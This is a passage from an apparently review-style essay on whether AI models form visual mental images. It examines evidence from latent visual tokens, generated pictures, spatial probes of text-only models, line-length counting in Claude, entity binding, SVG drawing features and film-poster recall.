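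To make these tokens visual, Yang and colleagues first prepare a helper picture for each training problem, such as a maze with the correct route drawn in red arrows. They average the picture's image tokens into a few lists of numbers, and the model learns to produce activations that point in nearly the same directions as those lists. In a second stage of training, only the words count towards the model's score, and the latent tokens are free to change.

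On maze planning, adding latent tokens and training with helper pictures raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.58 for models that wrote out their reasoning, and from 0.72 to 0.76 for models that answered directly. But latent tokens could help without containing an image. For instance, they give the model extra steps of computation, and the training may improve the model in other ways.

Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, tested whether the content of the latent tokens matters. They recorded how Mirage and three similar models solved 100 problems each. Then they deleted the latent tokens, shuffled them, or replaced them with tokens from another problem, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They summarised the change as a slope, where 1 means roughly no effect. For Mirage, deleting the latent tokens gave a slope of 0.87, while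 deleting the written reasoning gave 0.59. Shuffling gave 0.93 for the latent tokens and 0.68 for the text. Replacing either with material from another problem had little effect (0.94 and 0.92), so the two differed clearly only when they were deleted or shuffled.

The effect is weak partly because the tokens contain so little information. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, found that the latent tokens of Mirage and two other models were nearly the same whatever the picture or question. They also tested one of these models, Monet, on 30 questions about details of pictures. It answered 76.67 per cent correctly with the original pictures, but with only its latent tokens it did worse than models guessing from the text of the question. Li and colleagues then trained a model on the same data with the helper pictures turned into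 verbal descriptions, and it beat Monet by 4.0 and 4.9 points on two benchmarks.

An image-like step can help a model if the image is correct. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) point out that most training sets use cropped parts of the original picture as helper images. A model can get the same information from the picture itself, so it learns to ignore the latent tokens. They therefore built a task about rotating Tetris-like shapes in which the helper image shows the result of a rotation. The model answered 86 per cent of the questions correctly when the researchers supplied latent tokens made from the correct image, but only 33 per cent when it generated its own. A model given meaningless filler tokens scored 34 per cent, and chance was 25 per cent.

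So the model could use the result of a rotation but could not produce it, and producing it is the step for which people are supposed to need a mental image. The 86 per cent figure reflects an ability closer to reading a picture than to imagining one.

Luo and colleagues tried to fix this with a training method that penalises a model for making the same predictions whether or not its latent tokens are hidden. Changing the latent tokens then altered 29 to 37 per cent of final answers, up from 15 to 17 per cent. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 13.5 points higher than the original model's, but 10.8 of those points came from an earlier round of Mirage-style training and 2.7 from making the model depend on its latent tokens. The method rewards any dependence on the tokens, whether or not they have a picture-like layout.

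### Pictures that models generate

Unified models, which can produce both text and images, can include whole pictures in their reasoning. This is more like sketching than imagining, but it should help if a picture is what the models are missing. Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, tested both unified models and pairs of a vision-language model and an image generator. The model first wrote a hint describing a helpful picture, then answered with both the original and the generated picture as input. Across 13 pairs and ten tasks, the extra picture lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points.

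The losses were largest when the question was about a small object in a large picture, because the generator often changed or dropped the object. For 43 such questions whose hint asked for a closer view, cropping the original gave 72 per cent accuracy and generating a new picture gave 51 per cent. Failures more often started with the hint, which asked for the wrong thing in 66 per cent of those that Yu and colleagues examined by hand.

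The only consistent benefit was on a task that involved judging whether an object would fit in a given place, where accuracy rose for 12 of the 13 pairs, by up to 23.8 points. People might well use a mental image for this, since the scene doesn't exist yet. But in a further test with one pair, Yu and colleagues kept the hint the same and varied only the picture. The generated picture then added 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from −5.7 to 8.6. Much of the benefit may therefore come from putting the hypothetical scene into words.

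Better image generators would not solve the whole problem. *MentisOculi*, a benchmark by Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), includes a version of the Rush Hour puzzle, in which the solver must free a red car from a crowded car park. Models that drew pictures as they worked generally did worse than their text-only counterparts. On several of the benchmark's tasks, the models gained little even when the researchers replaced their drawings with correct ones. The text-only models did much better when given every car's position, size and orientation in numbers. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 then did about as well as people who looked at the puzzle, although this comparison group was only five doctoral students, two of whom had helped lead the study.

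Developers of unified models report more encouraging results. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes generated images as an intermediate representation that supports the model's reasoning. *Oddin* (2026) accepts that such images don't always help, but finds them good enough on suitable tasks to teach a model to use latent tokens. Pictures may therefore help models, but to show that a picture's content helps, researchers need controls like those of Yu and colleagues, which change the picture and keep the words the same.

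### Lists of lines and paths through space

Some visual puzzles are much easier for models than others. *Hyperphantasia*, a benchmark by Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues (2025), has 1,200 puzzles of four kinds. In one kind, the model sees a grid of numbered dots and a list of which ones to connect, and must name the number the lines would form. Gemini 3 Pro gets 96 to 98 per cent of these right, while GPT-4o, an older model, gets almost none. In another, part of one side of a triangle is missing, and the model must choose which of four points the side leads to. Gemini 3 Pro scores between 38 and 43 per cent, where guessing would give 25. People score 100 per cent on the easy versions and 89 on the hard ones. On puzzles about the path of a thrown ball, Gemini 3 Pro is close to chance, but people's scores also fall to about 50 per cent when they see less of the path.

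Gemini 3 Pro thus does best where the puzzle supplies a list of lines, and badly where the answer depends on continuing a line accurately. A propositional representation that recorded which points were connected, but not exact angles, would produce this pattern. Because the puzzles are given as pictures, misreading them would produce it too. A model that misreads an angle will choose the wrong point whatever format it then uses to represent the puzzle. The Rush Hour result makes this a serious possibility, because models there reasoned well about exact positions once they had them as numbers.

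Rotation remains hard for many recent models. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) reports accuracies on 90-degree mental rotation from 3.5 per cent for a GLM model to 40.1 per cent for a Claude model, compared with 46.4 per cent for people. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) also describes recent models as weak at three-dimensional rotation. Neither result favours a depictive or a propositional format, since a model could fail to rotate either an array or a list of coordinates.

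*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) ranks 14 newer models on how well they come up with visual ideas from text alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 rank highest. The paper scores each model relative to the others, and coming up with good ideas for pictures is a different skill from working out what a given figure looks like.

### What a correct answer reveals

Mistakes could be more informative than scores. *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models* (McCarty and Morales, 2026), a later conference abstract, reports that people and models made radically different mistakes on many of the letter puzzles. Models also agreed with one another more than people did. This suggests, as McCarty and Morales conclude, that people and models solve the puzzles differently, but the difference could be in the processes they use rather than the format of their representations.

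One example is a balloon with a string and a bow, which looks like a stick figure if the proportions are wrong. A propositional description that omits sizes, such as ABOVE(circle, line), fits both objects. A depictive image has to give the circle a size, but that size could be wrong. Researchers could distinguish these two causes of error by stating the proportions in the instructions. The mistake should then disappear if the solver only lacked the sizes, but might persist if the solver's medium distorts them.

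A model that solves an unfamiliar puzzle by naming the umbrella before anyone has mentioned one must have information about the shapes of the letters, and must have combined it according to the instructions. Word association alone is not enough to explain this, particularly for a figure made in four steps. But a list of strokes would be enough, as it was for the students in 1989, and in a model that reasons at length, the list may exist only in the text it writes.

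Behaviour could still help researchers choose between the depictive and propositional readings if they described the same figure in different ways and checked whether success depended on the description. Three of the 60 puzzles build a shape like glasses or binoculars in different ways, but three are too few for this test, and the instructions build the glasses from their natural parts. Hinton's overlapping triangles would be a better test if researchers gave the positions of the lines and forbade written reasoning. Missing the slanted parallelograms would suggest that a model used a propositional representation, but a model that found them might have either used a depictive image or calculated the answer internally from the coordinates.

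## Spatial layout in models that read only text

A model's activations might show whether it read an answer off an internal layout or calculated it from coordinates. This is easiest to study in models that read only text, because any layout in their activations must come from a description.

Board games provided the first evidence. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves, and a probe could then read the state of the board from its activations. Adam Karvonen later got a similar result for chess. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) cites these results as the reason to ask whether text-only models also contain visual layouts. A board is an especially easy case, though. Every move names a square, so a list with one entry per square would work as well for the model as a picture of the board.

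In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from a language model's activations. The model had learned these facts in training. In Kosslyn's theory, they would correspond to the coordinates in long-term memory, from which a person still has to build an image. An orderly geometry is not evidence of visual content, because the method also worked for dates, which have no visual appearance.

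### Directions for left and above

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025) tested scenes that the model had only just read about. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 household objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. A linear probe at the last word of each sentence identified the relation with an accuracy of 1.00 in all three reported layers, including for objects that were not in the probe's training data.

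The probe may have reached that score by detecting words rather than spatial layout, because each sentence states the relation outright and always in the same words. Tehenan and colleagues don't report whether the probe identifies the same layout in "The cup is above the table" and "The table is below the cup."

Their more interesting claim concerns how the six directions relate to one another. In ordinary space, left is the opposite of right and perpendicular to above. At layer 24, the model's direction for "left" was about 15 degrees from the exact opposite of "right". "Above" and "below" were 63 degrees from being opposites. "In front" and "behind" were 84 degrees from being opposites, which makes them almost perpendicular.

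The geometry became much more regular when Tehenan and colleagues reduced the data to three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. All three pairs were then within about 12 degrees of being opposites. Adding directions also worked better in the reduced space, though the match was looser. The sum of "above" and "right" was 67 degrees from the model's own direction for "diagonally above and right" in the full space and 28 degrees from it in the reduced one. Some mismatch in the full space is expected because activations also represent the objects and much else. Still, the front–behind axis hardly exists until the analysis has discarded most of the space, whereas the left–right axis is clear without any reduction.

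The objects' own activations also clustered by position, with a purity of 77.5 per cent. The paper doesn't specify which word's activation stands for the first object. This matters because, in "The cup is above the table", the model processes "cup" before the words that give the cup's position.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added one of them to the activation at the last token and asked the model where the object was. They tried each relation 100 times and counted a success when the answer contained the intended word. "Above", "below" and "left" succeeded every time, "right" 79 times, "in front" 62 times and "behind" only 5 times, for an overall rate of 74.3 per cent. They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it consists of several tokens, but this doesn't explain the lower rate for "behind", which is a single word.

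An edit so close to the output might work just by making the word "left" more likely. Asking the model about a third object, such as a lamp elsewhere in the scene, would help rule this out. Even success on that test would not establish a depictive format, because the analysis leaves out distances. Six relation symbols, with opposites pointing in roughly opposite directions, would account for everything Tehenan and colleagues found.

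The signal is much weaker when a model has to work out the layout. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models chains of relations, such as "A is left of B, B is above C", and asked about two objects that no sentence related directly. They scored their probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On English text, probes for the two objects' relative position scored 0.37 at the best layer in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.38 in Llama-3-8B. When the text described a series of turns, the probes could not recover the final direction at all.

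Qwen answered about half the questions about chains correctly and Llama only 4 per cent, although their activations were equally informative. Llama's score may reflect trouble with the multiple-choice format more than with space. The models' wrong answers were often right on one axis. This is at most a hint that the models store positions as lists of coordinates rather than as marks on a grid. One coordinate can easily be lost without the other, whereas losing a mark would lose both, but a mark in the wrong cell could also be wrong on only one axis.

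An and colleagues also gave the models a starting point and a list of movements. When they replaced middle-layer activations with those from a different path, the answers shifted towards the end of that path. The models therefore use a representation of one moving point's position in this task, which falls short of a layout. *SpatialText* (2026) found a comparable limit in models' behaviour. They retrieved stated facts about a room well but failed badly when they had to adopt the viewpoint of someone inside it.

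### Counting characters along a line

The most detailed account of a spatial quantity inside a language model concerns the width of a line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in documents with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths. In one example, the width is 50 characters and the current line, which ends in "also called", has reached 42. The model correctly breaks the line before "aluminum", which would take it to 51 characters, but not before "tin", which still fits.

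A linear probe in an early layer recovers the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variation took six dimensions. The probe's accuracy therefore does not show that the model stores the count along a single straight direction.

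Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features that divide the curve into overlapping stretches. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

The model uses this curve. When Gurnee and colleagues took the activation at 42 characters and replaced the average for 42 with the average for another count, they changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions did little harm except where the next token should have been a line break.

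The curve makes it possible to compare two quantities by rotation. The line width lies on a similar curve, and attention matches a query to a key most strongly when the two point the same way. A simplified version in two dimensions shows how this works. Let each character correspond to 2 degrees around a circle, so that a count of 42 points to 84 degrees and a width of 50 points to 100 degrees. If an attention layer first rotates the count by 16 degrees, the strength of the match is

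cos(84° + 16° − 100°) = cos 0° = 1

which is the maximum. A count of 72 and a width of 80 give the same result, because the match depends only on the difference between them. The layer can thus detect that eight characters remain, whatever the width of the line. This would not work if each quantity lay on a straight line. Attention would then multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing without a peak at the right distance.

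In Claude, several attention heads rotate the curve by different amounts. Their combined outputs give a precise estimate of how many characters remain. Later layers place this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues used their account to mislead the model. In files that list code changes, "@@" marks a place where a count might restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few with a strong effect mostly came from code or separators. The same method also made the model misjudge which of two pieces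 of text was longer.

They see a parallel with human visual illusions, in which context triggers a learned expectation that doesn't apply, but they say they aren't claiming a direct analogy. The effect doesn't favour a depictive format, because a counter that stored a plain number would also miscount if something restarted it in the wrong place.

The curve itself is better evidence for a depictive reading, because nearby counts have similar codes. But as counts move further apart, the similarity becomes negative and then rises again, so only short distances along the line of text correspond to distances in activation space. The comparison also takes a single step whether the end of the line is near or far, unlike the gradual scanning that Kosslyn proposed.

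More importantly, each activation is one point on the curve. The curve appears only when a researcher plots many activations together, and nothing in the activation for a count of 42 represents the tenth character. Each activation is something like a "you are here" marker without the map. It also marks a position in text the model is reading, which makes it closer to perception than to imagery.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several models with downloadable weights. The best probes reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B but only 0.36 in the much older GPT-2. In Llama 3.1 8B, the curve turned by an average of 1.94 degrees per character in its main plane. The signal usually peaked a few layers later than in Claude. T-Tech did not test whether the models use this signal.

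### Three objects, stored in two ways

The character count shows how little a good probe score reveals about format. Three objects in a row of four columns make the problem worse. The cup is in column 1, the spoon in column 2 and the book in column 4. One model attaches a coordinate to each object, and another fills in a grid:

```
coordinates        grid
                   column   1  2  3  4
cup    1           cup      1  0  0  0
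spoon  2           spoon    0  1  0  0
book   4           book     0  0  0  1
```

The first model stores three numbers. The second stores twelve, and the three numbers in each column show which object is there. A probe reads the spoon's 2 directly from the first model and recovers it from the second by weighting each cell by its column number:

1×0 + 2×1 + 3×0 + 4×0 = 2

Both calculations are linear and correct for every arrangement of the objects, so the probe scores an R² of 1 on each model.

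An intervention can distinguish the two models. In a second scene, the book is in column 1, the cup in column 2 and the spoon in column 4. The researcher tries to copy whatever determines the contents of column 2 from the second scene into the first. In the grid, this means replacing 0, 1, 0 with 1, 0, 0. The coordinate model has no separate part that determines the contents of column 2. Only a change to the spoon's number would empty that column, and copying that number from the second scene moves the spoon to column 4.

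| | Where is the spoon? | What is in column 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Column 2 | The spoon |
| Coordinates, after the edit | Column 4 | Nothing |
| Grid, after the edit | Nowhere | The cup |

To distinguish the two formats, the edit has to target a place. Steering one object to the left, as Tehenan and colleagues did, can't distinguish them because moving an object works in both models. In the grid, a researcher can move the spoon by copying its whole row. Even after editing a place, researchers would still need to test half-objects and empty columns to rule out a list organised by place.

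Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) show in *Mixing Mechanisms* that swaps of this kind are practical. They studied how models look up facts in lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". While a model was answering what Tim loves, they inserted an activation from a run on another list, where Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. The model should then answer "jam" if it looks up the second position, "ale" if it looks up Ann's name, and "pie" if it follows a direct pointer to the answer. If the insertion has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

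The model used all three mechanisms. In longer lists of 20 groups of three linked items, position determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. A model could likewise store a scene partly by place and partly by object, and an average over many scenes would hide this.

Existing evidence suggests that models store facts by object. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that models give an object and its attribute a matching internal label, and found that replacing the attribute's activation changes what the model attributes to the object. If models handle positions the same way, they attach coordinates to objects.

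A grid-like plot of activations does not establish whether a model's representation is depictive. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed by similar facts about Jose, who was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the activations for the cities formed a neat grid. One direction corresponded to the order in which the text introduced the people, and the other to the order in which it introduced the relations.

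The model also uses this grid. When Dai and colleagues moved the activation for "Berlin" around the plane, the model's score for Berlin as an answer was highest in Berlin's own cell and fell smoothly with distance from it. Disturbing these directions lowered accuracy, while disturbing random ones had little or no effect. Yet the grid is a table of facts. Its neighbouring cells represent neighbouring mentions in the text, and it does not encode how far Austin is from Berlin. Order of mention could also easily mislead researchers studying spatial descriptions. If a text lists objects from left to right, a code for order of mention will look exactly like a code for position, so they need to shuffle the order.

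Place-like features, such as those for character counts, also make it harder to tell a grid from a list. Suppose each object's coordinate is spread over four features, one for each column. Three objects would then need the same twelve numbers as the grid, perhaps stored at three different words. The two formats would differ only in how later layers use the numbers. The numbers function as a grid if some later step reads a whole column at once, whatever is in it, and as a list if every step starts by selecting an object.

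### A cup beside a book

No published experiment seems to have applied a probe trained on "left" and "right" to sentences that say only "beside", so it is unknown whether activations encode a side when the text doesn't specify one.

Nedungadi and colleagues asked text-only models to write code that draws a small picture, using prompts that left much of the layout open. They trained a probe on each model's activations for the prompt, recorded before the model wrote any code, to predict how often its drawings would fill each cell of a six-by-six grid. In all eight models, the probe did better than a prediction based only on the words of the prompt.

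For two of the larger models, GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B, they then split the drawn layouts into a shared part, which the other seven models also tended to draw, and a part peculiar to the model. The probe predicted the shared part with an R² of 0.55 and 0.57, compared with 0.29 from the words alone, but its R² for the peculiar part was about zero. Each model's peculiarities were consistent enough to allow scores of around 0.9, so randomness in the drawings does not explain the failure.

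A model's activations are the same every time it reads a given prompt. If they contained a definite layout that guided the drawing, the model's drawings should reflect it consistently, and the probe should have found it. This is reasonable evidence that the details were not fixed in advance, at least not in a form a linear probe can read. Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the particular layout is determined as the model writes.

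The result doesn't rule out that the models choose a side early. The probe was trained on only 145 prompts, and the shared layout could include such choices. If all eight models put the cup on the left, this analysis would count the left side as implied by the prompt.

*Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024), an earlier study of behaviour, gives weak support to the opposite view. It measured how strongly models preferred one continuation of a sentence to another. Their preferences were not significantly weaker when the sentence allowed both continuations than when it allowed only one. A model would behave this way if it had already imagined one of the two situations, but also if one continuation were more common in its training text.

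Activations might also represent the probability of each side. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-9B read sequences generated by processes with hidden states, a linear probe could decode the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. A sentence with "beside" might similarly produce an activation that favours left over right by 60 to 40. Over many such sentences, probe readings should cluster near the values for "left" and "right" if the model picks a side each time, and fall between them if it keeps both possibilities open.

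### An added workspace for objects

Magnan and Kozlowski (2026), in *The Missing Root*, gave a model somewhere to store a spatial layout, instead of looking for a layout in an existing model. They added a narrow set of spatial layers to Qwen3-1.7B, which increased its size by 4.4 per cent, and an external workspace with one row for each object. Each row has 37 numbers: two for position, two for orientation, one for size and 32 for the shape of the outline. The model reads a description, fills in the rows, updates them when an object in the text moves or turns, and then answers a question.

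Magnan and Kozlowski wanted to be sure the answers came from the workspace. Suppose a text puts a triangle at −0.6 and a cup at 0.2, moves the triangle 0.8 to the right, and asks whether it is now inside the cup. A model could calculate −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 from the words without using the workspace. So before answering, the model produces a special marker, after which it can attend only to the current rows and the question, not to any earlier text.

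They call this spatial understanding but deny that it involves pictures. In their view, spatial structure consists of coordinate frames, solid boundaries and the way objects move, none of which requires an image. They point out that people with aphantasia do well on spatial tasks and that people born blind develop accurate spatial intuition through touch and movement. They liken the workspace more to "mathematical touch" than to photography.

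The workspace is a coordinate list with a compact code for each object's shape. It is not depictive by the definition used here either, because its parts correspond to objects. It has no entry for an empty place or for the left half of a cup, and deleting a row removes an object wherever it is.

Yet this list always specifies a side. In 200 problems, the text gave only relations such as "left of", without numbers, and the model had to assign each object a position. The positions satisfied every stated relation in all problems with familiar nouns and in 99 per cent of those with nouns held out from spatial training. The model also correctly answered every question about a relation that the text had not stated. A model can therefore specify a definite side and infer unstated relations correctly without a depictive image.

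To check that the model relied on the workspace, Magnan and Kozlowski gave it 300 other problems and changed the rows just before it answered. They replaced them with the exact correct values, with zeros or with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Contents of the workspace | All | Naming a shape | Position | Contact and gaps | Combined puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
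| The model's own | 71 | 100 | 98 | 55 | 64 |
| Exact values | 70 | 100 | 96 | 58 | 61 |
| Zeros | 38 | 0 | 54 | 30 | 41 |
| Random numbers | 36 | 0 | 57 | 26 | 39 |

In the 200 problems without numbers, either zeros or random rows reduced accuracy on the unstated relations from 100 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is chance for yes-or-no questions.

These checks show that the workspace holds the information the model needs and that the model can read it. But the model had to rely on the workspace, because it had no other access to the scene when it answered. The results are therefore not evidence either way on whether an unmodified Qwen3-1.7B, which can always attend to the text, would form its own spatial layout.

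The table also shows that, even with exact values in the workspace, the model correctly answers only 58 per cent of questions about contact and gaps, so its difficulty is in reading the shapes rather than placing them. The model has rough information about what many objects look like. After Magnan and Kozlowski trained it to match 2,840 nouns to about 50 basic outlines, it gave suitable outlines to many nouns it had not been trained on, including a domed one for "umbrella". But to determine whether two objects touch, it has to compute where their edges lie from two sets of 32 numbers, and no part of either set represents a particular stretch of edge.

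## Drawings written as code, and pictures models can draw but not describe

A drawing can be written as text. In ASCII art, characters such as slashes and underscores form a picture. SVG, a web graphics format, lists shapes and their coordinates as code. A language model processes both as tokens, so researchers can compare its activations for a drawn eye with those for the word "eye".

*Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) made this comparison in Anthropic's Claude models. It presents its results as preliminary and mostly describes single examples, without counting how often each effect occurs.

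### One feature for drawn and written eyes

Researchers had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, removed any comments that might identify the parts, and examined features from a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature was active on the eyes in both drawings and on prose about eyes in several languages. They found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

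The eye feature activates only in the context of a face. An "@" alone does not activate it, but two do when they follow an underscore and a few slashes that suggest a forehead. In SVG, a small circle activates it only after a larger circle that could be a head. The feature sometimes activates on parts that aren't eyes, such as the ears and nose in a drawing of a dog. Tarng and colleagues compare this to people seeing animals in clouds.

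The same feature is active on a sentence about eyes, which has no layout, so its activity alone doesn't specify where an eye is or what shape it has. It represents content that the three notations share. A propositional representation could use it for "eye" in ABOVE(eye, mouth), and a depictive one could use it to label a region. To get evidence for one format over the other, researchers would have to find out how the model links the eye to a place.

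*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) uses models that generate both text and images to turn an activation from a question, a story or the model's own reply into a picture. The picture can help identify the activation's content but not its format, because an image generator returns a picture whatever format it receives.

### Moving a nose without changing the dog

An SVG file for a simple face might look like this, with labels added on the right:

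```
<circle cx="60" cy="60" r="50" fill="gold"/>       face
<circle cx="42" cy="48" r="6"/>                    left eye
<circle cx="78" cy="48" r="6"/>                    right eye
<path d="M 40 75 Q 60 95 80 75" fill="none"
      stroke="black"/>                             mouth
```

cx and cy give the position of a circle's centre, measured from the left and the top, and r gives its radius. Since each shape has its own coordinates, moving its line up or down the file often leaves the picture unchanged. In ASCII art, moving a character to an earlier line also moves it up the page.

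When Tarng and colleagues moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the face in the code, the eye feature stopped responding to them. In one SVG dog, they moved part of an eye to the top of the file, and the response to that part fell while the response to the other eye parts did not. In another dog, which a person had drawn, the nose came before the eyes in the code and activated no nose feature. After they moved the nose's line of code below the code for the eyes, a nose feature responded.

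The nose is the most informative of these examples. SVG paints shapes in the order they appear in the file, so a gold face that comes after the eyes will cover them, and a dog's head may cover an eye moved to the top of the file. But a dog's nose and eyes don't normally overlap, so the two versions of the second dog should look the same.

Information flows only forward through the code, so the model cannot have a finished inner picture when it processes the nose's line, because the eyes come later. The order effect only confirms this, since the order of the code should make no difference if the model recognised the nose by inspecting a finished picture. Someone listening to a list of coordinates would also fail to recognise a nose in the first circle, and might still have a complete mental image by the end.

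The mouth feature also seems to reflect a guess, based on incomplete information, about which shape is the mouth. In the first dog, it was most active on one of the curves that form the mouth. When Tarng and colleagues moved those curves away from the eyes in the code, it was most active on the red collar instead. The collar is a rounded red rectangle, which looks like a mouth, and they leave open whether its shape or its closeness to the eyes activated the feature.

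Reading activations after the whole drawing would show whether the model ever completes the picture. Researchers could prepare three versions of the dog:

- the nose comes before the eyes in the code
- the nose comes after the eyes
- a brown muzzle comes last and covers the nose

Researchers could follow each file with the same neutral words, such as "This drawing shows", and read the activations there. If the model has worked out the finished picture, the readings for the first two versions should show the same visible nose, and the reading for the covered nose should not. If the model only keeps its line-by-line guesses, the reading for the version with the early nose should still lack one.

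A match between the first two versions would not show which format the model uses, because a statement such as BELOW(nose, eyes) doesn't depend on the order of the file either. Covering half the nose with the muzzle would be a better test. In an array, the muzzle's colour replaces whatever was in the cells it covers. A list of shapes still contains the whole nose, so the model would need another step to work out which half is visible. The researchers would also have to stop later tokens from attending to the code, because the model could look up the whole nose there.

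### From a smile to a frown

A model that recognises a drawn smile may be unable to draw one. Tarng and colleagues therefore gave an unlabelled SVG smiley face to the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, and asked for a similar drawing. While the model wrote, they added or subtracted features chosen based on the features' activity on ordinary sentences.

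One of these, "say smile", makes the word "smile" more likely to come next. Subtracting it produced a frown in both SVG and ASCII. Subtracting it at about half the strength gave the SVG face a straight mouth. Adding a "say cat" feature gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle. A 2026 method called the J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, finds a comparable direction for every token in the vocabulary.

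The interventions show that content shared with prose can influence the geometry of a drawing. The straight mouth might suggest that the model gradually bends an image, but the code allows a simpler explanation. In the example file, the mouth starts at (40, 75), ends at (80, 75) and curves towards (60, 95). The vertical position of its middle is

(75 + 2 × 95 + 75) / 4 = 85

which is 10 units lower on the page than its ends, so the face smiles. Replacing 95 with 75 makes the mouth straight, and replacing it with 55 puts the middle at 65 and produces a frown. The model could therefore pass through a straight mouth by changing one number. Weakening the concept of a smile might also simply leave a face with a neutral expression. Neither explanation requires a depictive image.

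A better test would shift the mouth's position in the activations and ask the model to add a moustache. If the moustache moved too, the model would be using a representation of the layout, although that representation could still be a list of coordinates.

### Planning a drawing

Tarng and colleagues leave open to what extent a model "pictures, plans, and then draws an image". Nedungadi and colleagues come closest to an answer. They probed text-only models and found the general layout that a prompt implies, but not the particular layout that a model would draw.

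They also tested what happens when they moved a shape in a drawing from where the model had put it. They took programs that GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B had written, kept the first shape, and placed the second either in its original position or somewhere else on the 24-by-24 grid. The two versions differed only in the second shape's coordinates. The model then continued the program.

The clearest results came from drawings that were complete after the second shape. With that shape in its original place, GLM-4 added something in 43.8 per cent of continuations and Gemma in 2.5 per cent. When the researchers moved it, typically by nine cells, these figures rose to 84.6 and 41.2 per cent. Moving it by about four cells had a much smaller effect.

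The models thus respond to where shapes are, not just to which commands the program contains. Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models build a drawing step by step instead of only carrying out a fixed plan. This is probably right, but the experiment does not rule out a plan. The researchers themselves reason that a model with a plan should treat a moved shape as an error to correct, while a model without one should carry on as before. These models did not carry on as before, and Gemma was even somewhat more likely to draw where the shape had been, though GLM-4 was not.

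A rough idea of how the finished subject should look would explain these results without a detailed picture and would also fit the probe results. The experiment doesn't show what format that idea takes, because the researchers changed the code and not the activations.

The quality of a drawing is also an unreliable guide to whether a model imagined it. When a prompt gave the exact position and size of every shape, all eight models usually reproduced the shapes perfectly, but their drawings varied greatly in quality when they had to choose the layout. All eight also scored higher with SVG than with unfamiliar drawing commands, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 5. Nedungadi and colleagues suggest that the models had seen a lot of SVG in training, so a good SVG drawing of a face may come more from remembered code than from imagination.

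Models also usually draw without seeing the result. *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026) calls this "blind drawing" and shows the model the unfinished picture before it writes the next piece of SVG. It notes that pre-trained models struggle to use such pictures, so if a model doesn't benefit from them, that doesn't show it already has an inner picture.

### Film posters from memory

Some models can draw things they cannot describe. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations without web search, to describe them. Its picture of the poster for the second Harry Potter film met 16 of 17 requirements in one round of grading, while its description met only 10. The description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy, who are not on the poster.

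A second model, Claude Opus 4.1, drew up these requirements by comparing the pictures and descriptions with the real posters. Aerni and colleagues repeated the process three times and checked the results by hand. On average, the pictures failed about 6 per cent of the requirements, compared with 45 per cent for the descriptions.

The scoring exaggerates the difference somewhat because it includes requirements, such as "Snape is not present", that were based on mistakes in the pictures and descriptions being graded. The pictures contained no invented characters or objects, so these requirements came from mistakes in the descriptions, which failed about 95 per cent of them. The gap is still large without these items, with error rates of about 36 per cent for descriptions and 5 per cent for pictures in the round of grading that Aerni and colleagues report poster by poster.

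They also asked ChatGPT-5 to visualise each poster before describing it, and the descriptions were still much worse than the pictures. The model could not generate an image as part of its reasoning, so this tested only whether the instruction itself would help.

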